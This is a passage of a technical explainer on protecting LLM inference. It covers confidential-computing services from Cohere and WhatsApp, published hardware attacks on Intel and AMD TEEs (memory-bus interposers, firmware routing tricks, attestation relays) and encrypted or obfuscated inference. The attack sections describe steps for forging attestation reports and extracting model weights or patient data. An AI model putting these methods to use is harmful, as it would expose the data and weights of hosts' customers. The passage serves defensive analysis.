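Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gives each customer of its Model Vault service a separate deployment of its models. On 16 September 2026, it added confidential computing to the service at no extra charge. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a company director as saying that nobody, "including Cohere", can see customer data.

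The customer runs a small proxy program that checks the deployment before sending it any prompts. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two methods. With AMD processors, the proxy sends its own nonce and examines the CPU's evidence itself, but relies on an NVIDIA service to assess the GPU. With Intel processors, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a signed token that expires within minutes. Kerner found it unclear whether the check happens once at start-up or on every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy checks each session, and every response also carries a certificate that the customer's software can inspect.

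A matching measurement confirms only that the machine loaded the software Cohere approved. To learn what that software does, someone has to read the source code, rebuild the image and get the same measurement. Cohere's documentation describes the code as open and reproducible, but Kerner reported at launch that Cohere planned to open the full serving stack. A careful customer would ask for the name of an outside party that has completed the rebuild. Cohere's *Security Model* lists what remains exposed even if everything works, including the timing and size of messages and which model the customer calls.

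WhatsApp's Private Processing, which can summarise a user's unread messages, applies the same idea to a consumer service. Because few users will ever inspect the server's measurements, the app compares them with a log kept by an outside company, currently Cloudflare, and refuses to connect to software that fails this check. Meta could still write a version that leaks messages, but it would have to put that version in the log, where researchers might notice it.

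Meta also tries to stop anyone from singling out one person. The app first obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. It then connects through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta. A load balancer picks the server without access to the user's identity, so an attacker who had compromised one server could not steer a chosen victim to it.

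Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues found before launch, eight of them high-severity. Several involved data that the measurement did not cover. Meta fully fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four, and did not fix eight minor ones. The auditors attributed the issues to the implementation, not to TEEs themselves, and expected other services to repeat the same mistakes. They also noted that outsiders still had difficulty reproducing the software images, which limits what researchers can learn from the public log. Another review, by NCC Group (2025), did not cover the services or key management of Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA, so the system's users have to trust those companies on other grounds.

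In the Cohere and WhatsApp services, the company that owns the model also arranges the machines. A developer has a harder problem when a customer insists on running the model on the customer's own infrastructure. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released for this case. The developer signs a statement of the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights, and a key broker enforces those conditions much as in the launch above. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change, but a machine that already has the key can keep it, as with stored weights.

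OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on confidential AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests uses artificial certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing all 91 tests confirms that the protocol's logic works as written, but a developer still has to test the actual machine.

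Even a test on real hardware leaves one gap, which the standard shares with every service described here. The broker verifies that a chip is genuine by its signature, but an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can produce equally valid signatures elsewhere. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing chips.

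## How has confidential computing been broken?

Since October 2025, researchers have broken confidential computing by copying a chip's signing key, disabling AMD's protections at start-up, making servers read out-of-date memory and connecting clients to the wrong machine. Some of these attacks require a few minutes of physical access to the server, while others require only control of its software.

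### TEE.fail: recognising data without decrypting it

Server chips from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. If x is a block of data, a is its address and s is the chip's secret memory key, the chip stores

c = E(s, a, x).

The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can notice when it repeats.

This matters most when there are only a few possible values. Suppose a program signs messages with a 256-bit key, handles the key four bits at a time, and fetches one of 16 prepared values from memory for each piece. An observer who knows the encrypted form of all 16 values can recognise each one as it is fetched, and can recover the whole key after 64 fetches.

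In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this weakness to extract a signing key from a fully updated Intel server. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. They also needed control of the server's operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

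Intel certifies the stolen key for one particular machine, which uses it to certify the keys that sign its attestation reports. Anyone with a copy of the stolen key can sign a report describing any software, using any computer, even one without a TEE. The same method extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Those processors prevent the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but someone tapping the wires can still read the encrypted data.

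Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, cannot alter the memory encryption, so chips already in data centres will stay vulnerable.

### How an unprotected GPU passes as protected

In the hospital's launch, the key broker checks one report from the CPU and another from the GPU. The GPU's signature shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but not that it is attached to the machine asking for the key. To confirm the attachment, the broker relies on the CPU's report, which covers the driver that sets up the encrypted link between the two chips.

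An attacker with a leaked Intel signing key can sign a false CPU report describing the approved software and present it with a genuine GPU report from another computer. Both signatures are valid, so the broker sends the key it holds to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this attack on dstack, a toolkit for running programs in Intel's TEEs. Two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

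If the broker accepts any genuine Intel machine, an attacker can steal the developer's weights by tapping a single Intel server anywhere in the world and extracting its key, even if the weights were never on that server.

### Fabricked: protections that never start

Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that became public in April 2026, uses only software and needs no physical access to the server. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the motherboard's start-up firmware. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted, so AMD promises to stop this kind of attack.

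An AMD processor keeps a table of who owns each page of memory, and uses it to block the hypervisor from pages that belong to a confidential virtual machine. A security co-processor fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts, sending its writes over the chip's internal network. Schlüter and colleagues changed the routing so that these writes never reached the table. Start-up appeared to succeed, but the table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

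They used this to turn on a debug setting that lets the host read a confidential virtual machine's memory. A customer's attestation check reveals whether the setting is on, so the attacker waits until the check is over and then overwrites the encrypted setting. Since the attacker can't choose what the new contents decrypt to, each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. They also used it to replace the measurement of an altered program with that of an approved one, which worked every time.

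According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the company was able to fix this flaw with firmware, which it released for its main server processors in November and December 2025, months before the public announcement. AMD scored the flaw as a threat to integrity but not to confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that read a protected machine's memory.

The bulletin also lists the minimum firmware versions that should appear in attestation reports. A customer needs to put these in the release policy, because a malicious host has no reason to install the patch unless the broker refuses older versions. Schlüter and colleagues point out that, under ordinary disclosure practice, cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers so that they can install the patch, even though the cloud provider may be the attacker here.

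Two similar attacks followed. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) tricked the co-processor into changing settings that the hypervisor could not change itself. They describe weaknesses in the design of AMD's internal network that go beyond a single bug. *Mior* (September 2026) described sending the co-processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, which let the start-up checks pass while the protections stayed off. After three attacks on the same network, customers should not assume that the Fabricked patch made the network secure.

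An attacker who controls the host's software can also exploit StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes how a malicious host used it to disturb a protected program's calculations and recover a private key from one faulty signature. AMD issued microcode updates for the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Intel and Google found flaws in Intel's TDX, one of which could have led to full compromise.

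In some attacks, the attacker only observes the system. Schlüter and colleagues cite two earlier studies, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, that leaked a neural network's weights and its users' inputs by observing encrypted memory. In *TDXRay* (2026), its response to a study of side channels, AMD advises programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. This is difficult with a language model, which begins by looking up each word-piece of the prompt in a table.

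### DDRop: old data that still decrypts

Encryption hides what is in memory but does not show whether it is current. The guarantee that data is current is called freshness, and the server technologies from Intel and AMD lack it. If a program changes a dose from 50 to 5 milligrams and the write never reaches memory, the next read returns the old encrypted block, which still decrypts normally to 50.

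In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops chosen writes to memory. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. An attacker needs one short visit to install it, then control of the host's software to carry out the attack. The equipment used for TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down. DDRop's interposer works at full speed, so the host's customers are less likely to notice it.

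On Intel TDX, DDRop attacked the tables that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware fills a new table with blank entries before use. DDRop dropped those writes, so entries that the attacker had prepared stayed in the table. The attacker's own virtual machine could then reach any address in memory.

The damage from this attack depends on a TDX setting. In the default mode, called logical integrity, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original contents so that the victim saw nothing wrong. A stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks tampering between virtual machines that use different keys. Even in this mode, an attacker can forge the measurement of a virtual machine he launched himself, which would be enough to make the developer's key broker release the weights.

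SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's chips than on Intel's, and that no simple software patch is possible for either.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A client can verify a genuine attestation report and still send its data to someone else. In TLS, the protocol used for web connections, a server normally presents a certificate to show who it belongs to. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two versions of TLS that replace the certificate with attestation evidence: Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard.

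The hospital can tell from the evidence that approved software is running on a genuine chip, but not that the machine belongs to the host the developer chose. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to another machine that passes the same check. If that machine contains an interposer, the attacker can read the record.

In a relay attack, the attacker answers the hospital directly, forwarding its nonce to a genuine machine and passing the genuine report back. This is enough if the report covers only the nonce, as in the simplest case that Sardar (2026) describes. In the launch described earlier, the report covers H(n, p), where n is the nonce and p is the server's public key, so the attacker also needs the matching private key.

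Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697* records this flaw in CoCoS, a confidential-computing system also known as Cocos AI. The attack requires stealing the private key, which is difficult because the key should never leave the TEE, but the attacks on memory show how it could. Cocos AI's response, *TLS and TEEs*, lists other systems that the researchers found vulnerable to relay attacks, including WhatsApp's Private Processing.

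A software change can fix this problem. The server can include in its report a value t that both ends derive from their connection's secrets, so that the report covers H(n, p, t). A report relayed from another connection then has the wrong t. *Beyond the Identity Crisis* (Oina and Miladinovic) describes a repair to CoCoS that ties the evidence to the session in this way. According to *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), the vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn by its authors in July.

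Even when a report is bound to the session, the hospital cannot tell whose machine it has reached. *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) therefore proposes keeping ordinary server authentication alongside attestation and tying the evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigns to the machine.

Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that these attacks leave the hardware's root of trust intact. He works for Anjuna, a vendor that says its own design avoids the flaw, but he is right about this. The attacker would still get the hospital's record, even with the root of trust intact.

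### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD do not regard TEE.fail as a failure of their products. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD wrote that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Responding to earlier interposer attacks, Intel said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, a limitation it had published in 2021. Intel maintained that position in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), and both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

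The reply is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company but worries about hackers. A large data centre has guards and locked racks, and a remote hacker cannot install a circuit board.

It is much weaker when the customer distrusts the host itself, because the host controls physical access to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and orders from law enforcement as ways to gain that access. Chuang and colleagues found the same gap in blockchain services, some of which let anybody's machine join if it presents a valid attestation, which gives physical access to the very operator the service is designed not to trust.

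The hospital's threat model originally assumed an administrator who controls all the software but cannot open the chips. An interposer sits between the processor and its memory, so this administrator could use one without opening a chip. The hospital would instead have to assume that the administrator cannot open the server, and then ask who ensures this. Cohere's promise to its customers also depends on who prevents administrators from opening the servers.

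The scope of a threat model is partly a commercial choice. AMD issued fixes for one attack that needs physical access, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the threat model. AMD called the fixes defence in depth. That attack could be fixed in firmware, whereas deterministic encryption is built into the chip.

### What a repair would involve

Future chips could include a counter in the encryption so that identical data encrypts differently each time. To detect stale data, the chip also needs the latest counter for every block. It can combine the counters into a tree of hashes and keep the top hash inside the processor, where an interposer can't reach it.

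Intel's older SGX technology for personal computers protected memory against replay, but supported only up to 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel dropped these protections on servers to support a terabyte. With 64-byte blocks and eight entries under each hash, a hash tree needs 8 levels to cover the about 8 million blocks in 512 megabytes, and 12 levels to cover the about 17 billion in a terabyte. Every write changes a path through the tree, so a larger tree takes more storage and more work per write. Chuang and colleagues say that combining large memory with these guarantees needs further research.

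Until such chips exist, customers depend on physical custody, meaning locked racks, supervised maintenance and hardware checks before installation. Customers can also check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting proof that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or lists of individual processors in secure places. Intel suggests that platform owners use their machines' certificates to show which machines they control.

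A list of approved processors would stop an attacker who extracts a key from his own server and uses it to impersonate the developer's host, because his processor is not on the list, but it would not stop a technician who taps a listed machine. Proof of location has the same limit, because it only shows that the machine is in the host's building, where the host's staff work.

A manufacturer can also revoke the certificate of a machine whose key has leaked, though this only works if key brokers check for revocations. Someone has to discover the leak first, and checking signatures won't reveal it, because a report forged with the leaked key has a valid signature.

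### Which attackers it still stops

| Attacker | Does confidential computing stop them? |
|---|---|
| An intruder who takes over ordinary software on the host, outside the TEE | Yes, against known attacks, if the firmware is current and the broker insists on it |
| A host administrator who also controls the start-up firmware | Doubtful on AMD after Fabricked, BREAKFAST and Mior; less public evidence on Intel, whose design is harder to inspect |
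| Someone on the host who watches timing and memory accesses | Only partly; it depends on how the protected program uses memory |
| Someone on the network who diverts or relays connections | Yes, if the client checks the server's identity and the report belongs to that connection |
| Someone elsewhere with a leaked attestation key | Only if the broker accepts reports from listed machines alone, or the manufacturer has revoked the key |
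| A technician with a few minutes at the server and control of its software | No, on current Intel and AMD servers |
| A state that can compel the host to give it access | No, if the state can also install an interposer |

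## Can a model compute on data that stays encrypted?

A server can run a model on a record it cannot read by using either of two cryptographic methods, but in 2026 both are far too slow for a model of the size the hospital wants. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Neither method depends on a chip to keep the record secret, so a technician who taps one server's memory with an interposer learns nothing about the patient.

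### Multiplying two secret numbers

Suppose the hospital has the number 7, from a patient's record, and the developer has the number 3, one of the model's weights. They want to multiply the two numbers, but neither will show the other its number. In this example they keep only the last two digits of every result, so 107 counts as 7.

The hospital splits its 7 into two shares, 45 and 62, which add up to 107. It picks the first at random, keeps it, and sends the other to the developer. A single share reveals nothing, because any number from 0 to 99 was equally likely. The developer splits its 3 into 81 and 22 and sends 81 to the hospital. They could now add the two secrets without exchanging another message, since each party can add the shares it has.

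Before the parties can multiply, they must receive shares of two random numbers, a = 5 and b = 2, and of their product, c = 10. Neither party knows any of the three numbers.

| Number | Hospital's share | Developer's share | Secret value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, from the record | 45 | 62 | 7 |
| y, the weight | 81 | 22 | 3 |
| a | 15 | 90 | 5 |
| b | 33 | 69 | 2 |
| c = ab | 74 | 36 | 10 |
| Result, xy | 57 | 64 | 21 |

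Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. They show each other the results and so learn two differences, x − a = 2 and y − b = 1. Since x = a + 2 and y = b + 1,

xy = c + 2b + 1a + 2×1 = 10 + 2×2 + 1×5 + 2×1 = 21.

Each party can calculate only its own part of this sum. The hospital computes 74 + 2×33 + 1×15 + 2 = 157 and keeps the last two digits, 57. The developer computes 36 + 2×69 + 1×90 = 264 and keeps 64. The two shares add up to 121, which becomes 21 under the same rule.

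The differences 2 and 1 reveal nothing about the hidden numbers as long as a and b stay secret and the parties use them only once. If the hospital hid its next number, 9, with the same a, the developer would see a difference of 4 and know that the second number was 2 larger than the first.

*FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a system for classifying long documents privately, uses the same formula with 44-bit numbers in place of two digits. Every multiplication of two secrets requires an exchange of messages, and a comparison, such as checking whether a secret number is negative, requires even more data. A model performs billions of these operations, so the network can easily become the bottleneck.

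The two parties can produce the triples themselves with slower cryptography, or a third party can supply them. In another arrangement, the hospital gives one share of the record to each of two servers and takes no further part. The hospital has to trust the two operators not to collude, because anyone with both shares can add them up to recover the record. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which the servers also need fresh key material for every run of the model.

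### Calculating with a number nobody has decrypted

The small RSA example from the beginning allows a little calculation on encrypted data. With the public numbers 33 and 3, the message 4 encrypts to 31 and the message 2 encrypts to 8. If somebody without the private key multiplies 31 by 8 and divides by 33, the remainder is 17, which decrypts to 8, the product of 4 and 2. RSA can't add encrypted numbers, though, and a model needs both addition and multiplication. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first scheme that allows any number of both.

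Most work on language models uses a later scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It handles decimal numbers approximately. If E encrypts with the hospital's public key, D decrypts with its private key and f is the model, the server calculates an encrypted answer c from E(x) such that

D(c) ≈ f(x).

The server uses ordinary, unencrypted weights, and only the hospital can decrypt the answer.

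A CKKS ciphertext packs many numbers into "slots", often 32,768 of them, and one operation acts on every slot at once. To combine numbers in different slots, the server rotates them. If four slots contain 1, 2, 3 and 4, rotating them by two places and adding the result to the original gives 4, 6, 4, 6. Rotating that by one place and adding again gives the sum, 10, in every slot. Rotations are slow, so researchers work hard to arrange the numbers well. A model with 8 billion weights represents each word-piece by about 4,000 numbers, which would leave seven-eighths of the slots empty. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the empty slots with copies of the same numbers so that one multiplication replaces several.

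The other difficulty is a limit on successive multiplications. Encryption adds a little random noise to the data, and calculation increases it. Multiplication also makes the stored numbers longer. If a scheme stores 3.14 as 314 and 2.00 as 200, their product is 62,800, which the server has to divide by 100 to get 628, the stored form of 6.28. In CKKS, each such division removes a factor from the modulus, a very large number that sets how much room the ciphertext has. When the factors run out, the server can't multiply any further. The number of multiplications left is called the ciphertext's level.

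Bootstrapping resets the level. The server essentially runs decryption under encryption, using an encrypted version of the private key, and gets a fresh ciphertext of the same number. This is slow and, as *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) notes, adds further error. It also uses up levels. In *ENSI*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with 48 levels, of which bootstrapping takes 20, leaving 28 for the model.

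Much of the recent progress comes from bootstrapping less often. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents AR-HE, a system that runs GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. AR-HE reduced the number of bootstraps per new word-piece from 11,751 to 1,072, and the time from 4,715 seconds to 544, by packing data more tightly, skipping unnecessary work and storing encrypted results for earlier word-pieces.

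### Softmax, activation functions and normalisation

CKKS can add, multiply and rotate, which is all that a matrix product requires. A product of encrypted data and known weights typically uses a single level. But a language model also contains functions that no finite series of additions and multiplications can calculate exactly. Softmax, which turns a list of scores z into proportions, is

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

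and so needs exponentials and a division. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by the square root of their average square. Activation functions such as SiLU, which is x / (1 + exp(−x)), bend the data between matrix products.

Researchers replace these functions with polynomials. For example, a server can approximate 1/√v by starting with a guess y and repeatedly replacing it with y(1.5 − 0.5vy²). With v = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, this gives 0.472 and then 0.498, close to the true value of 0.5. Each round takes several multiplications in a row. The method by He and colleagues uses a different type of polynomial, of degree 60, for normalisation. Its average error is about 4 in a million, but it uses 19 of their 28 levels.

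A polynomial approximation is accurate only over a limited range, and its error can be very large outside it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this for SiLU by using a degree-4 polynomial only between −4 and 4, returning 0 below that range and x above it. At x = 4, SiLU is 3.93, so returning x gives an error of 0.07. This method depends on comparing secret values, which MPC can do directly but CKKS would have to approximate as well.

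Another way to speed up encrypted computation is to change the model. He et al. replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which treats each score separately and so avoids summing over the whole row. *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (2023) reported that replacing the most computationally demanding functions with simpler ones made a combined HE and MPC system five times as fast and cut its communication by 80%. In *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference*, Chen, Pan et al. (2026) instead use TFHE, an encryption scheme that can look values up in a table. Their system combines the lookups with numerical methods because the tables alone are not precise enough.

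Matrix products use few levels, but they can still take most of the time. *MOAI* (2026) reports timings for each layer of Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, for a one-token input. Multiplying by the weights took 18.3 of the 24.1 seconds per layer, bootstrapping took 3.4 seconds and SiLU took 0.8 seconds.

In He and colleagues' test, by contrast, products with the weights took less than 1% of the time. The weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the server adds or subtracts instead of multiplying. The test also used inputs of 2,048 word-pieces, which the model's attention layers compare with one another by multiplying encrypted values together. These products took 87% of the time, and the replacement for softmax took another 10%. The proportions are approximate because some operations ran on a GPU and others on an ordinary processor.

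Hybrid systems use HE for matrix products and MPC for the other functions. To convert an encrypted 7 into shares, the server adds a random number under encryption, say 38. The hospital decrypts the sum and gets 45, while the server keeps −38, which is 62 modulo 100. 45 and 62 are the shares from the first example. Converting back produces a fresh ciphertext, so Zhu and colleagues never need to bootstrap. However, the hospital's computer has to stay connected and do part of the work.

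### How fast it is

The table below lists several of the best-known systems. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) summarises EncryptedLLM, an open-source system for GPT-2. The results for THOR, AEGIS and EncFormer come from comparisons by Yu and colleagues or Zhu and colleagues. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| System and method | Model | Hardware | Time | Data exchanged | Accuracy lost |
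|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENSI (HE) | 700 million weights | A100 GPU and 32-core processor | 16 minutes for the listed operations on 2,048 word-pieces, averaged over 32 inputs | Input and output | 0.9 to 5.8 points, on a different model |
| MOAI (HE) | 8 billion weights | GPU | 24 seconds per layer for one word-piece, averaged over a batch | Input and output | – |
| Cachemir (HE) | 8 billion weights | GPU | Under 100 seconds per new word-piece | Input and output | – |
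| AR-HE (HE) | GPT-2 small | H100 GPUs | 77 minutes for the prompt, then 9 minutes per new word-piece | Input and output | Some word-pieces differ |
| EncryptedLLM (HE) | GPT-2 | GPU | Much faster than on an ordinary processor | Input and output | Minimal, according to the summary |
| THOR (HE) | Designed for models such as BERT | Ordinary processor | 67 times as long as Cachemir | Input and output | – |
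| AEGIS (HE) | BERT, 110 million weights | Four A100 GPUs | 84 minutes for 2,048 word-pieces | Input and output | – |
| FESC (HE and MPC) | 84 million weights | One A100 GPU | 77 minutes for 2,048 word-pieces | 73.8 GB | 0.5 points on average from approximation |
| EncFormer (HE and MPC) | BERT, 110 million weights | One GPU | 2.2 minutes for 128 word-pieces | – | – |

The figures in the table are not directly comparable, so they don't rank the systems. Judging by the matrix sizes, ENSI's 16 minutes probably cover only one of the model's 16 layers, in which case a full pass would take more than four hours. An average over a batch is also a poor measure of how long one user waits. FESC and AEGIS classify a document in a single pass, while Cachemir and AR-HE generate text one word-piece at a time. *FuseFSS* likewise avoids a direct comparison with BOLT and BumbleBee, two older hybrid systems,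 because they use different protocols and hardware.

Even two figures for the same model can be hard to reconcile. AR-HE's formula predicts 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per new word-piece for Llama-3-8B, at least 16 times Cachemir's total time. AR-HE chooses each word-piece under encryption and feeds it back into the model, so the hospital can stay offline until the end. Its figure is also a projection, whereas Cachemir's is a result that Yu and colleagues report from their own system.

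Choosing a word-piece under encryption is difficult. A model normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 and works through its vocabulary, adding up probabilities until the total passes that number. A small error can make it select the neighbouring entry instead. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) adapts this procedure to CKKS and reorders the vocabulary to make the choice more stable.

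On accuracy, He and colleagues call their encrypted results nearly comparable to the ordinary ones, but the score on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, fell from 71.7% to 65.9%. PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Zhu and colleagues did better, with approximations that lowered scores by 0.5 points on average and encryption that never lowered them by more than another 0.5. They checked the effect of encryption on a tenth of their test documents, because running all of them once would have taken an estimated 823 days on one GPU.

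Even so, progress has been rapid. *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* (2024) found that HE slowed inference by nearly six orders of magnitude. Cachemir takes 100 seconds where an ordinary GPU takes well under a tenth of a second, so it is still at least a thousand times slower. At that rate, a summary of 300 word-pieces could take more than eight hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take about six weeks. Confidential computing, by comparison, can slow well-tuned software by less than 10%.

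Adding GPUs helps some systems much more than others. FESC took 77 minutes on one GPU and 36 on four. AR-HE, tested on a very small model, gained only 11 to 13% from running independent bootstraps on two or four GPUs. One obstacle, according to *TurboFHE* (2026), is that some steps of the encryption scheme combine pieces of a ciphertext that may be on different GPUs, so the GPUs have to keep exchanging data.

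The speed of hybrid systems also depends on the network. FESC's 73.8 gigabytes take about 10 minutes to send at 1 gigabit a second but 98 minutes at 100 megabits, longer than the calculation itself. Document length matters less for FESC than for most systems, because Zhu and colleagues replaced attention, which scales with the square of the length, with a method that scales linearly.

*Cryptography-based privacy-preserving large language models* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies HE and MPC to inference, choosing training data and retraining models. Few of these methods have reached ordinary users. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts, all of which relied on running a model locally, removing sensitive words, or using a trusted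 execution environment.

### What the hospital still has to assume

Research on encrypted inference usually assumes "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol correctly but may try to learn more from the messages they receive. Yu, He, Zhu and their colleagues all assume this. This is a strong assumption for a hospital that doesn't trust the host.

In the multiplication example, the developer could send the hospital 65 at the end instead of 64. The hospital would then calculate 22 instead of 21 and have no way of noticing. With HE, the server could run a smaller model or change the answer while it is still encrypted, so the summary might be wrong even though the record would stay secret.

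A zero-knowledge proof could show that the server did the right calculation, but it would require more computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds proofs to ordinary, unencrypted inference on a model with 70 billion weights. Proving five of the model's 163 parts took 1,259 seconds on a machine with 256 hardware threads. Running the model in a form that allows the proofs took up most of the total time.

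HE also protects the hospital better than the developer. The server needs the unencrypted weights, so if a cloud host owns the server, the host can copy them. The developer could encrypt the weights too, but then every multiplication by a weight would involve two encrypted numbers, which is slower. The two parties would also need a way to compute on data encrypted under different keys.

Under homomorphic encryption (HE), the server still learns some facts about the request, such as the length of the input. HE does not prevent distillation, and it stops the developer's safety filters from reading the prompt.

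### Disguising data more cheaply

Obfuscation disguises data with an operation that anyone who knows the secret can easily reverse, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee of encryption. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) describes a scheme for data centres with a few confidential GPUs and many ordinary ones. A confidential GPU keeps the sensitive data and sends disguised versions to the ordinary GPUs, which do some of the matrix multiplications.

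Let H be a matrix with one row of numbers for each word-piece and W a matrix of publicly known weights. The confidential GPU picks a random invertible matrix A, mixes the rows by calculating AH, and sends the result to an ordinary GPU, which multiplies it by W. The confidential GPU then reverses the mixing:

A⁻¹(AHW) = HW.

Suppose two word-pieces have the values 3 and 5 and the weight is 4. The confidential GPU might send 2×3 + 5 = 11 and 3 + 5 = 8. It gets back 44 and 32, and recovers 44 − 32 = 12 and 2×32 − 44 = 20, which are 4×3 and 4×5. It uses a new A for every batch.

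The new matrix avoids a flaw in earlier schemes. STIP, a 2023 scheme, shuffles the model's weights into a secret order and uses the same order to disguise the user's data. If the original weights are public, anyone who sees the shuffled ones can work out the order by comparing the two. Belikov and Fedotov point out the same flaw in KV-Shield, which *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* proposed. GELO leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the secret in A, so comparing weights doesn't reveal it.

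Mixing can still leak information. The fastest choice for A is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the data without stretching it. However, if A is orthogonal, (AH)ᵀ(AH) = HᵀH, so the ordinary GPU can calculate how the columns of H vary together. Belikov and Fedotov therefore add "shield" rows of large random numbers, which make up about 5% of the batch.

They tested the disguise with programs that separate mixed signals, like those that pick out one voice from several microphones. With weak shields, the best reconstructed rows were almost identical to the originals, with similarity scores of 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 in larger batches. With shields ten times as long as a typical row, those scores fell below 0.28.

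A neural network trained for the attack did better. Its easier task was to identify which texts were in a batch. Guessing would put 6% of the probability on the right texts, but the network put 50% on them against the same type of strong shield on data from the Llama 2 model. Against the shield that worked best across both models tested, it still put 23 to 26% on them. Recovering individual word-pieces was much harder, and the network did little better than chance when a batch mixed many texts. With only four texts in a batch and weaker shields, it put up to 41% of the probability on the right word-pieces, compared with about 6.5% for guessing. This is worrying for the hospital, because its long records might fill most of a batch on their own.

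Belikov and Fedotov argue that GELO is secure because many different pairs of A and H produce the same mixture, so an attacker can't identify H from the mixture alone. They state that this is "not a cryptographic proof." The argument is weaker for real data, because a language model's internal numbers follow strong patterns, which an attacker can use to rule out most of the pairs. In their sample, rows of 4,096 numbers effectively varied in only about 123 independent directions. The analysis also assumes that the ordinary GPU returns correct results and that the trusted execution environment keeps its data secret. Because GELO relies on that environment, it is exposed to the hardware attacks described earlier.

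The speed advantage is uncertain too. In a test of the matrix products alone, they took 20 to 33% longer with GELO for most batch sizes. In a prototype that ran a 7-billion-weight model across several GPUs, throughput fell from 3,679 to 669 word-pieces a second, mainly because of the time spent preparing and moving data. Belikov and Fedotov consider this an engineering problem that better software could solve. But GELO sends out only the matrix products in the attention layers, which by their count are about a third of the model's work on weights. The confidential GPU would still have to do the other two-thirds, even if moving the data took no time.

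## How can a user check which model is answering?

To know which model is answering, a user has to check that the file of weights came from the developer, that the model has the properties the developer claims, and that this model, not a cheaper one, wrote the answer. A digital signature is enough to check where the file came from, and it takes almost no computation. The other two checks require special hardware, statistics, or proofs that take a lot of computation. A customer who sees only the text of the answers has to rely on statistics, which can't prove which model wrote a particular answer.

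### Signing and checking a model file

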